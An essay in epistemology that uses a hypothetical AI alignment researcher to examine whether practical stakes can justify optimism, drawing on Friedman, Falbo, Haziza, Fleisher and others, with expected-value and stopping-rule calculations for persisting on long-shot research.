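Friedman herself leans towards giving up the general permission to believe what one has excellent evidence for. People would often be allowed to follow their evidence, but not always. Suppose a diner who should be working out the bill eavesdrops instead and learns that someone at the next table had twenty-eight people over for Thanksgiving. On this view, the diner made an epistemic mistake in acquiring that knowledge. Friedman admits that this is hard to fit with ordinary ideas about justification. Knowledge is supposed to be justified, and it is strange to call a belief justified while saying that the believer wasn't allowed to form it.

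Even if there is a single domain, as Friedman claims, the same reasons need not bear on everything in it. A legal code can contain rules about both parking and perjury, but a driver's urgent need for a parking space has no bearing on whether they may lie in court. Similarly, a single set of epistemic norms could let importance guide Ines's choice of work and let only evidence set her credence. So the separation view could hold even if Friedman is right about the domains, but it would be threatened if, within the single domain, a belief's usefulness to inquiry could make up for a lack of evidence.

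Even separating the domains wouldn't isolate belief from practical reasons. As Friedman points out, if ZIP is a purely practical norm, then practical norms regularly make it wrong to form beliefs that the evidence supports. Defenders of the separation view can accept this, because on their view practical reasons can bear on when Ines should think about the chance of success, but not on what she should conclude.

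### What the revision would mean for optimism

In all of Friedman's examples, the norms of inquiry forbid beliefs that would interfere with the inquiry. She says that the window counter doesn't succeed by believing things the evidence doesn't support. In her sketch of revised norms, she expects them to permit believing what the evidence supports when doing so serves one's inquiries in the right way. That adds a condition to the old permission and keeps the requirement of evidence.

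Suppose Ines is running an experiment that needs her full attention until six o'clock. Under Friedman's revised norms, it might be an epistemic mistake for her to spend the afternoon updating her forecast for the field, but they give her no permission to raise it to 60 percent.

David Domínguez's *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn* illustrates the difference with an example meant as an objection to Friedman. Erika, out for an idle walk, checks a reliable website to see whether her favourite film is showing that evening and learns that it is on at eight. Eric, an estate agent, looks up the same film on the same site when he should be checking a property for problems before two buyers arrive. If ZIP is an epistemic norm, Eric's belief about the film is epistemically impermissible and Erika's is permissible, although they have the same evidence.

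Domínguez thinks this makes epistemic assessment depend far too much on people's practical circumstances, and concludes that ZIP is a practical norm. But he accepts that even if ZIP were epistemic, people would still have to judge by the evidence. Eric's work can make it wrong for him to look up the film, but not right for him to believe that the film starts at nine.

There is a gap in this defence, however. Friedman leaves open whether her revised norms would include a general ban on forming beliefs without excellent evidence, and ZIP doesn't contain one. Without such a ban, ZIP can be combined with the first claim of the optimism dilemma:

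1. Ines wants to figure out how AI can be aligned.
2. She can do so only through years of sustained work.
3. Sustained work requires believing that success is likely.
4. So believing that success is likely is a necessary means to figuring out how AI can be aligned.
5. By ZIP, she ought to believe it.

If ZIP is an epistemic norm, this "ought" is epistemic too, and Ines would have an epistemic obligation to believe something her evidence doesn't support. Friedman doesn't draw this conclusion. The third premise is the weakest, since some people evidently do keep working when success is unlikely. But Friedman says she is partial to a stronger principle than ZIP, on which inquirers ought to take the *best* means to their ends. On that principle, Ines ought to be optimistic even if her research doesn't require it, as long as no other available means works as well.

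### A scientist who needs to be liked

In *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* (2023), Falbo develops this kind of problem into an objection to basing all epistemic norms on inquiry. Falbo describes Enzo, a self-conscious scientist who once fell out badly with his colleagues. Worrying about being disliked has made him too depressed to do research before. His new colleagues avoid him in the lunchroom, and he has overwhelming evidence that they find him rude and obnoxious. Through wishful thinking, he comes to believe that everyone in the lab thinks he is the friendliest person there. His confidence rises and his experiments go well.

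Enzo's belief promotes his inquiries, so a theory on which beliefs are evaluated by how well they serve inquiry seems to imply that his belief is rational. Falbo thinks this is clearly wrong. Ignoring some evidence, as the window counter does, might be acceptable, but Enzo believes something his evidence plainly contradicts.

A defender of Friedman could reply that the false belief will damage Enzo's inquiries into other questions, such as why his relationships never last beyond a first date. Falbo answers that Enzo may not care about those questions. Perhaps everyone also has a general aim of believing what is true, which Enzo's belief frustrates. But the window counter would have that aim too, and ZIP lets her sacrifice many true beliefs to get the one she needs. It is hard to see why an important inquiry could outweigh the general aim for her but not for Enzo.

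The first of these replies works better for Ines than for Enzo. Enzo can do chemistry without knowing whether people like him, but Ines needs to know how tractable her problem is to decide which method to try and when to change direction. Her inflated belief would be a wrong answer to a question she keeps facing in her research. But on this reply, the case against optimism still depends on her job, as it does on the pragmatist's.

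*Interventions in inquiry* (Carr 2025) discusses a similar case. A researcher has decisive evidence that a close coworker has been cruel behind their back, but will do far better research by rejecting that claim. Carr uses the case against the view that people should hold whichever beliefs lead to the greatest accuracy overall. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, shows how this view could recommend optimism. It is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

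Suppose the chance of solving alignment is 10 percent. Ines's honest credence of 0.1 has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. A credence of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.6² = 0.34, which is worse by 0.25. But suppose that being cheerful lets her complete two extra experiments, each of which raises her credence about some technical question from 0.5 to a well-founded 0.9. Her expected score on each question falls from 0.25 to 0.09, an improvement of 0.32 in total. Her beliefs are then more accurate overall by 0.07, so on this view she ought to be an optimist.

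Carr rejects the view and gives a further example to show that maximising accuracy is also a bad guide to inquiry. A biologist finds an isolated ecosystem of peculiar plants and fungi whose future is very hard to predict. Burning it to ash would make its future easy to predict, but good inquiry doesn't require that. Similarly, alignment researchers could improve their forecasts by all giving up. If nobody else could succeed, they could then be certain of failure, and their expected score would drop from 0.09 to 0.

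Carr argues that people can come to have true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, and that only discovery is valuable for inquiry. If so, optimism isn't justified as inquiry because it helps to make itself true. Making alignment succeed would be excellent, but the reason to do it is practical, and it doesn't make an optimistic forecast a better piece of inquiry.

In Falbo's second kind of example, a belief is rational but useless. Giada is reading under a tree when a bird flies past, and she comes to believe that one did. She wasn't inquiring into birds and never will. Her belief seems rational simply because it fits her evidence.

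Falbo concludes that some epistemic norms don't come from inquiry, and that norms of inquiry are best understood as practical. A cook who wants to make a gourmet dinner has a reason to go to the grocery store, but we don't need gastronomic norms to explain that reason. Similarly, inquiry has an epistemic goal, but that doesn't make the norms for reaching it epistemic. If it did, there would be epistemic norms about eating lunch, since people inquire badly when they're hungry. Falbo takes this last point from Sophie Horowitz, who holds that advice to eat a sandwich doesn't belong in epistemology.

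Falbo compares epistemic norms to moral norms to explain why people should follow them even when they don't serve their inquiries. People ought to keep their promises even when it doesn't advance their own goals, and perhaps they ought to follow their evidence even when it doesn't help them find things out. This doesn't fully answer Friedman's challenge, since it doesn't explain where the authority of evidence comes from. But it does show that being unhelpful to someone's inquiry may be no better an excuse for violating an epistemic norm than being unhelpful to their goals is for violating a moral one.

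If Falbo is right, the separation view follows easily. Practical norms govern Ines's research, and a separate norm requires her credence to fit the evidence. However, Enzo's case by itself supports only the weaker conclusion that some rule about evidence must hold regardless of what is useful. That rule could still belong to the same domain as the norms of inquiry.

### Keeping the evidence rule in a single domain

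Eliran Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, shows one way to do this. He accepts for the sake of argument that ZIP is epistemic and changes the norm of belief instead. On his version, someone with excellent evidence for a claim ought to believe it *if they take a stance on it*. They can comply either by believing the claim or by taking no stance.

Haziza thinks the old norms conflate two questions, "What should I believe?" and "What should I take a stance on?" Once he separates them, Friedman's window count no longer conflicts with the norm of belief, because she takes no stance on the passers-by while she counts.

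He has other reasons to prefer the conditional norm. At any moment people have excellent evidence for many claims and can't come to believe them all at once, so they couldn't follow a norm that required it. Many of the claims are also too trivial to be worth thinking about. For example, anyone who knows that it is raining has excellent evidence that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese.

Haziza compares a belief formed when the believer should have been doing something else to a selfie that a student takes during an exam. Taking the picture was against the rules, but having it on the phone afterwards isn't. Similarly, the diner shouldn't have eavesdropped, but there is nothing wrong with still believing there were twenty-eight guests. This makes Friedman's account of knowledge that people weren't allowed to acquire much less awkward.

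Haziza's proposal is close to what the separation view needs. Ines can decide for practical reasons whether to think this afternoon about the chance of success. If she does, she has to go by the evidence. His norms concern outright belief, but the same idea works for credences. If she forms an estimate, it should be the one her evidence supports.

Haziza's view has one consequence that an optimist could exploit. Haziza thinks people have to correct an unsupported belief only when they reconsider it, because correcting every such belief immediately would again require them to do many things at once. So if Ines had formed an estimate of 40 percent in more hopeful times, and the evidence had since become less favourable, Haziza's rules would let her keep that estimate until she next thought about the matter. She could then put off thinking about it for as long as possible.

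David Thorstad later argued that inquiry has no epistemic norms of its own, but he first defended a different answer. *Inquiry and the epistemic* distinguishes between judging an inquiry and judging the belief it produces. In his practical example, Mudge sees a child drowning and flips a coin to decide whether to help. The coin lands heads, so she saves the child. She did what she ought to have done, but she decided in a terrible way. Thorstad holds that, similarly, an inquiry can be bad and the resulting belief good, or the reverse, without contradiction. The window counter would inquire badly if she watched the crowd, although her beliefs about the crowd would be perfectly rational.

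Thorstad applies this to the head of a research laboratory, whose rudeness has given her plenty of evidence that her employees don't love her. If she believed they didn't, she would get much less done. He says that avoiding the evidence may be a rational way for her to inquire, but that it would be irrational for her to believe she is loved. In a footnote he adds that even the avoidance may not be rational given all her epistemic goals, because one false belief may lead to many others.

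On this view, Ines's 60 percent would be irrational no matter how much research it led to. But refusing to read the critics might sometimes be good inquiry, so separating work from belief may not rule out self-deception.

Falbo objects that Thorstad's two kinds of judgment don't stay separate. Simply *having* a belief can help or hinder an inquiry, so norms of inquiry seem to apply to beliefs as well. The laboratory head's comforting belief would then be rational by one epistemic norm and irrational by another. Thorstad could reply that norms of inquiry don't apply to beliefs. Falbo prefers to call the belief practically useful and epistemically irrational, and to treat these as different kinds of assessment. Either way, the belief still conflicts with the evidence, however useful it is.

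Will Fleisher also rejects the idea that norms of inquiry are merely practical. According to Falbo, he argues that epistemic norms cover the entire domain of inquiry, which is close to Friedman's position. But in addition to belief, he recognises attitudes that resemble it, such as endorsement, which is a researcher's commitment to a claim for the purposes of research. He holds that a theory's being easy to test can be an epistemic reason to endorse it. (Such considerations are promise reasons, which favour working on a theory without being evidence for it.)

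Ines could therefore endorse her method because it is easy to test, design her experiments around it and defend it in seminars. Her reason would count as epistemic on Fleisher's view, because it promotes successful inquiry, but it still wouldn't be a reason to raise her credence above 10 percent. A unified domain doesn't threaten the separation view if it contains several attitudes and the reasons for one aren't automatically reasons for another.

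### Can importance be a reason to suspend judgment?

Friedman's work suggests another way practical importance might affect belief. If curiosity about a question involves suspending judgment on it, and importance is a reason to be curious, then importance looks like a reason to suspend judgment. Suspending judgment rules out believing an answer, so importance would also be a reason against believing one. Philosophers call this effect zetetic encroachment. Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan defend it, and Friedman seems sympathetic to something like it.

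The idea could explain a familiar pair of cases. Hannah wants to deposit her paycheck on a Friday afternoon, but the lines at her bank are long. She remembers that the bank has been open on a Saturday before, so she believes it will be open tomorrow and goes home. In one version, nothing important depends on depositing the check soon. In the other, she can't pay her mortgage unless the money is in her account by Sunday. Many people think that her belief is rational in the first version but not in the second, although her evidence is the same. A defender of zetetic encroachment can say that the high stakes make the question of whether the bank will be open more important, which gives her more reason to be curious about it and so to suspend judgment.

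The importance of a question seems to be the right kind of reason for Hannah to suspend judgment, because important questions are the ones that deserve curiosity. A cash prize for being curious would be the wrong kind of reason.

One of Michael Vollmer's two arguments against zetetic encroachment starts from the fact that people can suspend judgment with or without curiosity. Someone might have no opinion about what Julius Caesar ate for breakfast on the day he died and no wish to find out, but have no opinion about whether a friend's tumour is benign and want very much to know. Vollmer combines this with the view that reasons favour one option only in comparison with another. The importance of the tumour question is a reason to suspend judgment with curiosity rather than without it, but not a reason to suspend judgment rather than believe the answer. Whether to believe depends on how good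 the evidence is.

Vollmer's other argument doesn't depend on that view of reasons. Curiosity comes in degrees, and any degree of it involves suspending judgment. Suppose Hannah should have a curiosity of 2 out of 10 about her question when the stakes are low and 8 when they are high, and her reasons for having the right level are equally strong in both cases. Since both levels involve suspending judgment, her reasons for suspending judgment are also equally strong. The stakes therefore change how curious she should be without changing the case for believing.

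If only curiosity above some threshold, such as 5, counted as suspending judgment, the high stakes would make a difference. But Vollmer points out that raising the stakes again, for example by having someone threaten Hannah's family, would make no further difference, because her curiosity is already above the threshold. People who think stakes matter usually think she would need even better evidence in that case.

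Neither argument is decisive. Someone who accepts zetetic encroachment will probably say that importance can favour suspending judgment over belief, since that is the point in dispute. They might also say that incuriosity about a vital question is a worse mistake than incuriosity about a minor one, so the reasons for the right amount of curiosity get stronger as the stakes rise. But Vollmer does show that a link between curiosity and suspension is not enough to get from "this question matters" to "don't believe an answer yet."

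Even if zetetic encroachment is real, it is of little use to an optimist. The importance of alignment would be a reason to suspend judgment about whether researchers will succeed, and so a reason against believing either that they will or that they won't. Lord and Sylvan also hold that a question can be so unimportant that people should suspend judgment about it without curiosity, but then unimportance is also a reason against belief.

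At most, this could give an optimist some protection against despair. Suppose Ines has a colleague who is 96 percent confident that alignment will fail, and that 95 percent is normally enough for outright belief. If the importance of the question raised that threshold to 99 percent, the colleague should suspend judgment and leave the question open, which might make it easier to keep working. But the colleague would still put the chance of success at 4 percent and should plan using that figure.

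Zetetic encroachment normally doesn't affect credences. Most philosophers who think that practical stakes affect outright belief don't think they affect credences, though Jie Gao is an exception. Ines can be very curious about whether alignment will succeed and have a credence of 10 percent that it will, just as someone can be desperate to know a lottery result without thinking they probably won.

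One version of the idea would favour optimism. Vollmer considers the suggestion that being more curious about a question means having a more open mind about it, and that the most open-minded credence is 50 percent. Someone mildly curious about whether it will rain might have a credence of 80 percent, while someone deeply interested would be closer to 60. On this version, the importance of alignment would give Ines a reason to move from 10 percent towards 50, but it would also give a confident colleague a reason to come down from 90.

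Vollmer objects that this makes credences depend on something other than evidence. It also has absurd results. Astronomers shouldn't move their estimate of the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth next year towards 50 percent just because the question is extremely important.

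## What justifies working on a problem that will probably not be solved?

Ines's credence that researchers will solve alignment in time should stay at 10 percent until her evidence changes, however much depends on solving it. So she needs a reason to spend years on work she expects to fail. Scientists have often been in this position, and philosophers of science have tried to explain why some of them were right to carry on.

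### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid, which they often blamed on stress, causes peptic ulcers. They had good evidence for this, since much research supported the acid theory and treatments based on it worked reasonably well. A well-known 1954 study had also suggested that bacteria can't survive in the stomach. Around this time Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began working on the theory that bacteria cause many ulcers. They turned out to be right and later won a Nobel Prize.

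Fleisher (2022) argues in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* that the two men were inquiring well even though the evidence was against them. He suggests, as an idealisation, that a reasonable credence in the bacterial theory at the time was about 0.15.

To explain why this was rational, he borrows a distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it from the philosopher of science Larry Laudan. Accepting a theory roughly means believing it, while pursuing it means working on it, for example by running experiments, refining it or answering objections. Whether scientists should accept a theory depends on the evidence for it, but whether they should pursue it also depends on other things. Laudan wanted to explain how scientists can reasonably abandon a successful theory for a new one. The new theory will almost certainly have less evidence behind it, and if scientists only worked on theories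 they already had reason to accept, they would never find out that it was better.

Pursuing a theory still requires some evidence. Marshall and Warren had seen bacteria in stomach samples, and they knew that the 1954 study hadn't used the silver stain that makes such bacteria visible. This evidence weakened the main reason for ruling out their theory, though it didn't make the theory probable. A person who sets out to prove that the Earth is flat has no comparable evidence.

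Marshall and Warren's choice to investigate whether bacteria cause ulcers was reasonable given what they knew in 1980, and it would have been just as reasonable if the bacteria had turned out to be harmless. Most long shots fail at a credence of 0.15. Their Nobel Prize can make success look more likely than that, because few people write about scientists who pursued an unlikely theory that turned out to be false.

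Ines is trying to build something, not to explain a disease, but her project depends on the claim that a weaker AI system can reliably supervise a stronger one. She can pursue that claim without accepting it.

### Reasons to pursue a theory that aren't evidence for it

Fleisher discusses three promise reasons in detail.

A strong reason to work on a theory is that it can be tested, because a test produces evidence whatever the result. Being testable should barely raise anyone's confidence in the theory, since most testable theories are false. Suppose Ines can find out in two months whether her supervising model detects sabotage that a stronger model hides in computer code. She expects that it won't. If she is right, she and others can stop spending time on that version of the method.

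Another reason to pursue a theory is that it comes with a good analogy. Physicists worked out a lot about gases by comparing atoms to billiard balls. A good analogy starts from something people understand well, has clear parallels with the new subject and leaves room to find more. Ines might compare her supervising model to an auditor checking the books of a more skilled accountant. Auditors make surprise inspections and compare records kept by different people, and she could try both with AI models. She might learn something from the experiments even if the analogy eventually failed.

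The third, more surprising reason to pursue a theory can be an anomaly, a fact that the theory has trouble explaining. An anomaly is evidence against the theory, but it also gives researchers something specific to work on. Tycho Brahe and other astronomers who kept the Earth at the centre of the universe were unhappy with how their theory explained the apparent backward motion of the planets. They tried to improve the theory with methods borrowed from astronomers who put the Sun at the centre. Their failure became useful evidence that the theory was false.

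Fleisher admits that calling a theory promising because it has problems stretches the word. Researchers also risk treating every failure as a reason to continue. An anomaly is a good reason to continue if it suggests an experiment that nobody has tried, but a project also needs a rule for when to stop.

What the rest of the field is doing can also give researchers reasons to pursue a theory. Almost nobody was working on the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1980, so two more people could contribute more to it than to research on acid. Researchers can also agree too early that a theory is false and then discourage one another from working on it, so the agreement persists. Marshall and Warren had trouble getting others to consider their theory for this reason. Disagreement can also be useful, since in psychological experiments, groups whose members disagree are better at spotting invalid arguments.

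These social reasons would be hard to turn into grounds for optimism. If nobody is working on Ines's method, that may be because competent people have looked at it and decided it won't work. A consensus that it won't work is strong evidence that it won't, and even ordinary disagreement is usually a reason to be less confident. So the fact that nobody is working on her method can give Ines more reason to work on it but less reason to expect it to work.

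### Does it matter whether these reasons are epistemic?

Fleisher groups promise reasons and social reasons together as "inquisitive reasons". An inquisitive reason favours doing something because it is likely to help an inquiry succeed, and to help in the right kind of way. He argues that inquisitive reasons are epistemic, even though they aren't evidence, because they share three features with evidence:

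1. They serve the same aims. Evidence helps people believe what is true, and testing a theory does so less directly.
2. They apply to people who don't care about those aims. If someone blurts out the ending of a film, a listener who had hoped not to hear it has as much reason to believe it as anyone else. Similarly, an archaeologist who cares only about good weather may prefer to study whether a style of pottery is Mayan, although many people are already doing so and almost nobody is investigating whether it is Inuit. We can still criticise the archaeologist's choice as a piece of inquiry.
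3. They differ from reasons of the wrong kind. In an example from Roderick Firth, an atheist scientist can win a grant only by coming to believe in God, and could use the money to discover many truths. Those truths would be no support for the belief. Similarly, a scientist who works slightly better after a good sandwich has a reason to join the laboratory near the sandwich shop, but the shop doesn't make the theory studied there more worthy of pursuit.

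The sandwich example is a problem for Fleisher because the sandwiches would help the inquiry. He answers that people can't weigh every small influence on their work, so scientists follow an unspoken rule of ignoring the kinds that are usually weak. This seems right about sandwiches, but it doesn't cover similar influences that are stronger. If Ines did twice as much good work on questions she enjoys, she could hardly dismiss her enjoyment as too weak an influence to matter. Falbo treats norms of inquiry as practical, so she doesn't have to separate the influences that count from those to be ignored.

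If Fleisher is right, some of the reasons for working on a problem are epistemic too. This is consistent with the separation view, which doesn't imply that only practical reasons may direct inquiry. Fleisher also says that his account is compatible with evidentialism about justified belief.

So his argument mostly relabels part of the separation view, though it does add a way to criticise Ines. If she chooses a project because of the stakes when another project would teach the field more, she may be choosing well overall but less well as an inquirer. The new label could also mislead people outside philosophy. A funder who hears that there are "strong epistemic reasons" to back an approach may think it will probably work, when the speaker only means that it is easy to test and few people have tried it.

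### Weighing the odds against the stakes

An experiment can teach researchers a lot without making AI any safer, and Ines cares about safety as well as knowledge. The usual way to combine the odds of a project with what it could achieve is to calculate its expected value:

expected value = (chance that the work succeeds × value of success) − cost

Suppose one project has a 5 percent chance of achieving something worth 100, and another has a 40 percent chance of achieving something worth 5. Before costs, the first has an expected value of 5 and the second has an expected value of 2. If they cost the same, Ines should choose the first, even though it will probably fail. But if the first costs 4 and the second costs 0.5, their expected values after costs are 1 and 1.5, so she should choose the second.

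The chance in this formula is how much Ines's own work raises the field's chance of success. If the field has a 10 percent chance of solving alignment without her and a 10.1 percent chance with her, she should use 0.1 percentage points. If she only does what others would have done, her work may be worth almost nothing even if the field succeeds.

The formula also leaves out what people learn from failure. If a failed attempt at the first project would still teach the field something worth 2, the project's expected value rises by 0.95 × 2, or 1.9. Testability matters because a clear negative result is more useful than a confusing one.

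High stakes may justify working on alignment instead of payments software, even when success is unlikely. If solving alignment is worth a million, a one in a hundred thousand chance of solving it is worth 10. But success is worth the same whichever alignment method achieves it, so Ines's choice between methods depends on how likely each is to succeed and what resources it requires. The stakes can't justify working on one method when another is more likely to succeed with the same resources.

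The formula also shows why inflating her estimate wouldn't help Ines choose. Suppose she talks herself into believing that the first project has a 60 percent chance of success. It already beat the second, so her choice between those two stays the same. But now suppose a third project, which costs no more, has a 10 percent chance of achieving something worth 80. Before costs it is worth 8, so she should prefer it, but her inflated estimate makes the first project look as if it is worth 60. Overrating a single project can only change her choice by making her pick it when her honest estimate favoured something else. (Optimism might still help her work harder once she has chosen, but that is a question about motivation.)

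She doesn't need a precise estimate. If the two projects cost the same, the first is the better choice as long as its chance of success is above 2 percent, so she would still have chosen correctly if the true chance were half her estimate of 5 percent. But if she learned that it was 1 percent, she should switch.

### Working as if alignment were easy

Some projects will help only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. Suppose Ines has a credence of 0.1 that it is easy, meaning that modest improvements to current methods will be enough, and a credence of 0.9 that it is hard. She can choose between two projects with the same cost:

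| Project | Value if alignment is easy | Value if alignment is hard | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve current methods | 10 | 0 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |
| Study the hard problem | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

Improving current methods is the better project, even though it will probably be useless, because it would help much more if alignment were easy than the other project would if alignment were hard. While she designs her experiments, Ines can assume that alignment is easy. This is one way of "playing to her outs", which means planning for the situations in which she could still succeed.

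Ines can assume that alignment is easy while she does her research, but she has to drop that assumption when she advises on deployment. Suppose the company asks her whether to release a powerful model, which would be worth 10 if alignment is easy and would do 100 worth of damage if it is hard. If her credence that alignment is easy is 0.1, the expected value of release is 1 − 90, or −89. If she mistook her working assumption for a belief, she would put the value at +10. Release would break even only at a credence of about 0.91.

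A project is also much less likely to succeed when it needs several convenient assumptions. If it will work only if three independent assumptions are true, each with a probability of 0.1, the chance that all three are true is one in a thousand. Success would then have to be worth 450 for the project to match even the 0.45 in the table.

Some alignment researchers reject the strategy of assuming that alignment is easy. Both that strategy and the argument on the field's forums for continuing to work on hard alignment start by multiplying the probability of each possibility by how much you could achieve if it were true. People who assume that alignment is easy often say that we are doomed otherwise, which amounts to claiming that nobody can achieve much if alignment is hard. But someone who thinks it probably is hard, and who has a plan that seems workable in that case, should keep working on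 it.

In Ines's example, studying the hard problem becomes the better project if it is worth more than about 1.1 instead of 0.5. So two researchers can agree about how hard alignment is and still choose different projects, because one has a better idea of what to do if it is hard.

Another part of the forum argument is that researchers should cooperate with their counterfactual selves, the people they would have been if things had turned out differently, and shouldn't take refuge in falsehood. Cooperating with counterfactual selves doesn't seem to change the calculation, because the averages are the same as before. Suppose there are ten versions of Ines, one in a world where alignment is easy and nine in worlds where it is hard. If they all improve current methods, one achieves 10 and the rest achieve nothing, an average of 1.0. If they all study the hard problem, nine achieve 0.5, an average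 of 0.45.

The warning about falsehood is more useful. It applies to anyone who starts by assuming that alignment is easy and ends up believing it, but not to Ines as long as her credence stays at 0.1.

Some people who work on current methods think the evidence shows that alignment is easy, or at least not very hard. They aren't playing to their outs, and they disagree with Ines's credence of 0.1 that alignment is easy. Only evidence can settle that disagreement, and it could change what she should do. If it lowered her credence below about 0.048, she should study the hard problem, even if that is worth only 0.5.

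### Is it wrong to ask a question that may have no answer?

A more pessimistic researcher might think there is no chance of success. Haziza's *Norms of Inquiry* surveys several norms that philosophers have proposed about which questions people may inquire into.

The ignorance norm forbids inquiring into a question while knowing the answer, which would explain why "I know it's raining, but is it raining?" sounds so odd. Ines can easily comply, since nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Friedman's stricter rule forbids keeping a question open while *believing* an answer to it, so a colleague who believes alignment is impossible could not investigate whether it is without breaking the rule.

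That seems too strict, because people often double-check things they believe or even know. Someone who knows they locked the front door may still go back to make sure. Friedman argues against double-checking, but it seems reasonable when a mistake would have serious consequences. For the same reason, someone who believes alignment is impossible has good reason to check that claim again.

In *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, Willard-Kyle argues that people should inquire into a question only if they know it has a true answer. For example, someone who knows nothing about the sizes of the inner planets shouldn't wonder whether Earth or Mars is the largest, because for all they know it is Venus. The norm doesn't apply to conditional questions, so Ines can still ask how AI can be aligned, if it can be.

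Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, doubts that this kind of rewording makes anyone a better inquirer. In 1667 Johann Joachim Becher proposed that burning things release a substance later called phlogiston. Suppose he had investigated why they release it. There is no such substance, so the question has no true answer, but Falbo thinks Becher would have done nothing wrong, because research is how people discover mistakes like this. Willard-Kyle agrees that such questions can lead to discoveries but still regards them as mistakes.

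Falbo proposes a more permissive norm, on which people may not inquire into a question if it is rational for them to be sure that they won't improve their understanding of it at all. Suppose Duff, a baker, wants to know the exact weight of the first loaf of bread ever made. He knows that the question has a true answer, so Willard-Kyle's norm doesn't rule out his inquiry. But he also knows that there is no record of the loaf. He reads article after article and interviews archaeologists without making any progress, and he should have given up much sooner.

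Unlike Duff, Ines can produce new evidence by running experiments, and she will almost certainly learn something about supervising AI even if her method fails. Some philosophers prefer a stricter norm, that people shouldn't inquire into a question if it is *impossible* for them to know the answer. Even this norm doesn't forbid inquiring into a question they will probably fail to answer.

It also matters in what sense alignment is impossible. There may be no method of alignment, or there may be one that nobody can find in time. A proof that no method exists would be extremely valuable, since it would be a strong reason not to build superintelligence. The question of whether AI can be aligned would be unanswerable only if nobody could ever find out whether a method exists.

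It would be hard to establish that a problem will not be solved. Raleigh's *What can We Know about Unanswerable Questions?* discusses the philosophers Charles Peirce and Nicholas Rescher's idea that we can't identify specific scientific questions that will never be answered. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but he and his brother flew in 1903. This is only partly reassuring for alignment researchers, because they have a deadline. If someone builds superintelligence in 2035, an alignment method discovered in 2090 will be too late.

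Another norm, which Haziza takes from Plato's *Meno*, permits people to inquire into a question only if they could recognise a correct answer. This norm may be a bigger problem for alignment. In Haziza's example, Ben is looking for the prime factors of 105 but can't multiply, so he doesn't realise that he has found them when he considers 3, 5 and 7. Alignment researchers could have the same difficulty with a system too capable for them to check, because they might not be able to tell a method that works from one that only seems to.

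Haziza says it isn't yet clear what the ability to recognise an answer consists of. People can also acquire it, as Ben could by learning to multiply. But Ines should include this ability in her estimate. If she has a 10 percent chance of finding a method that works and a 50 percent chance of recognising that it works, she has only a 5 percent chance of ending up with one that anyone has good reason to trust. Making sure she could recognise a working method would help as much as doubling her chance of finding one.

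A researcher may be allowed to pursue a question without being required to. Archer (2019) argues in *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions* that someone who believes a question is unanswerable can reasonably decline to investigate it while having no opinion about the answer. So someone who leaves alignment research for this reason doesn't have to claim that AI can't be aligned. Falbo adds that an inquiry that satisfies the permissive norm may still be too expensive or dangerous to be worth doing.

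Almost any serious alignment project would teach somebody something, so the norm will rarely rule one out. More often, evidence about tractability counts against a project by lowering its expected value until something else is more worthwhile. Evidence that the stakes are higher can offset this when Ines chooses what to work on, but not when she estimates the chance of success. Suppose she learns that the first project's success would be worth 200 instead of 100, and that its chance of success is 2.5 percent instead of 5. Its expected value before costs is still 5, so she has as much reason to work on it as before, but she should be half as confident that it will succeed.

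## How long should researchers persist when an approach keeps failing?

Each year Ines works on her method without a result is evidence that it doesn't work. She should lower her estimate of its chances, and at some point she should stop. Economists have a simple model for finding that point.

### A rule for stopping

Suppose the method is either viable or not, and Ines starts with a credence p that it is. If it is viable, it produces a breakthrough at a rate of r per year, so the chance of still having none after t years is exp(−rt). If it isn't viable, it never produces one. A long wait is therefore more likely if the method isn't viable, and Bayes' theorem gives the effect on the odds of viability, p/(1 − p):

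odds after t years = starting odds × exp(−rt)

Ines then compares the cost of a little more work with what she can expect to gain from it, which is the expected-value rule applied to the next month and not to the whole project. If success is worth V and the work costs c per year, she should continue while

p × r × V > c

where p is her current credence. She doesn't need to look further ahead. Her credence only falls while the method keeps failing, so if the next month isn't worth its cost, no later month will be either.

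Let p = 0.2, r = 0.3 and c = 1. The starting odds are 0.25, and each year without a breakthrough multiplies them by 0.74. If success is worth 100, Ines should stop when her credence falls to 1 in 30.

| Starting credence | Value of success | Credence after 5 years | Credence at which work stops | Years until work stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 5.3% | 3.3% | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 5.3% | 0.33% | 14.4 |
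| 0.5 | 100 | 18.2% | 3.3% | 11.2 |

If success were ten times as valuable, Ines would keep working for nearly eight more years, but she wouldn't be any more hopeful. As the separation view requires, her credence after five years is 5.3 percent in both cases, because the value of success, V, appears in the condition for continuing but not in the formula for the odds.

In the last row, Ines has talked herself into a starting credence of 0.5, although her evidence supports 0.2. She would have worked on the method for the first 6.6 years with either credence, but the higher one keeps her going for another 4.6. When those extra years begin, her evidence supports only a 3.3 percent credence that the method is viable, so they have a 2.5 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. She can expect to gain 2.5 from them and give up just over 4.5. At the start, the plan based on 0.2 is worth 11.4 and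 the plan based on 0.5 is worth 9.7.

The honest plan will probably fail too. It has only a 17 percent chance of producing a breakthrough before Ines stops.

After 6.6 years Ines might say that her method is fine but slower than she thought. If the true rate is 0.1, the years of failure are weaker evidence against the method, and her credence should be 11 percent instead of 3.3 percent. But even if the method is sound, a lower rate makes it less likely to succeed next year. At that rate she should stop after 8.1 years, so this explanation justifies only about eighteen more months of work.

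### What one group's failures are worth to others

Economists call this kind of problem an exponential bandit. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine, and "exponential" describes the distribution of the waiting time for a success. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyzes several players who choose between a safe option and a risky one that might succeed. Because the players learn from one another's results, each has an incentive to let the others run the experiments. When players base their decisions only on their current beliefs, the group experiments too little.

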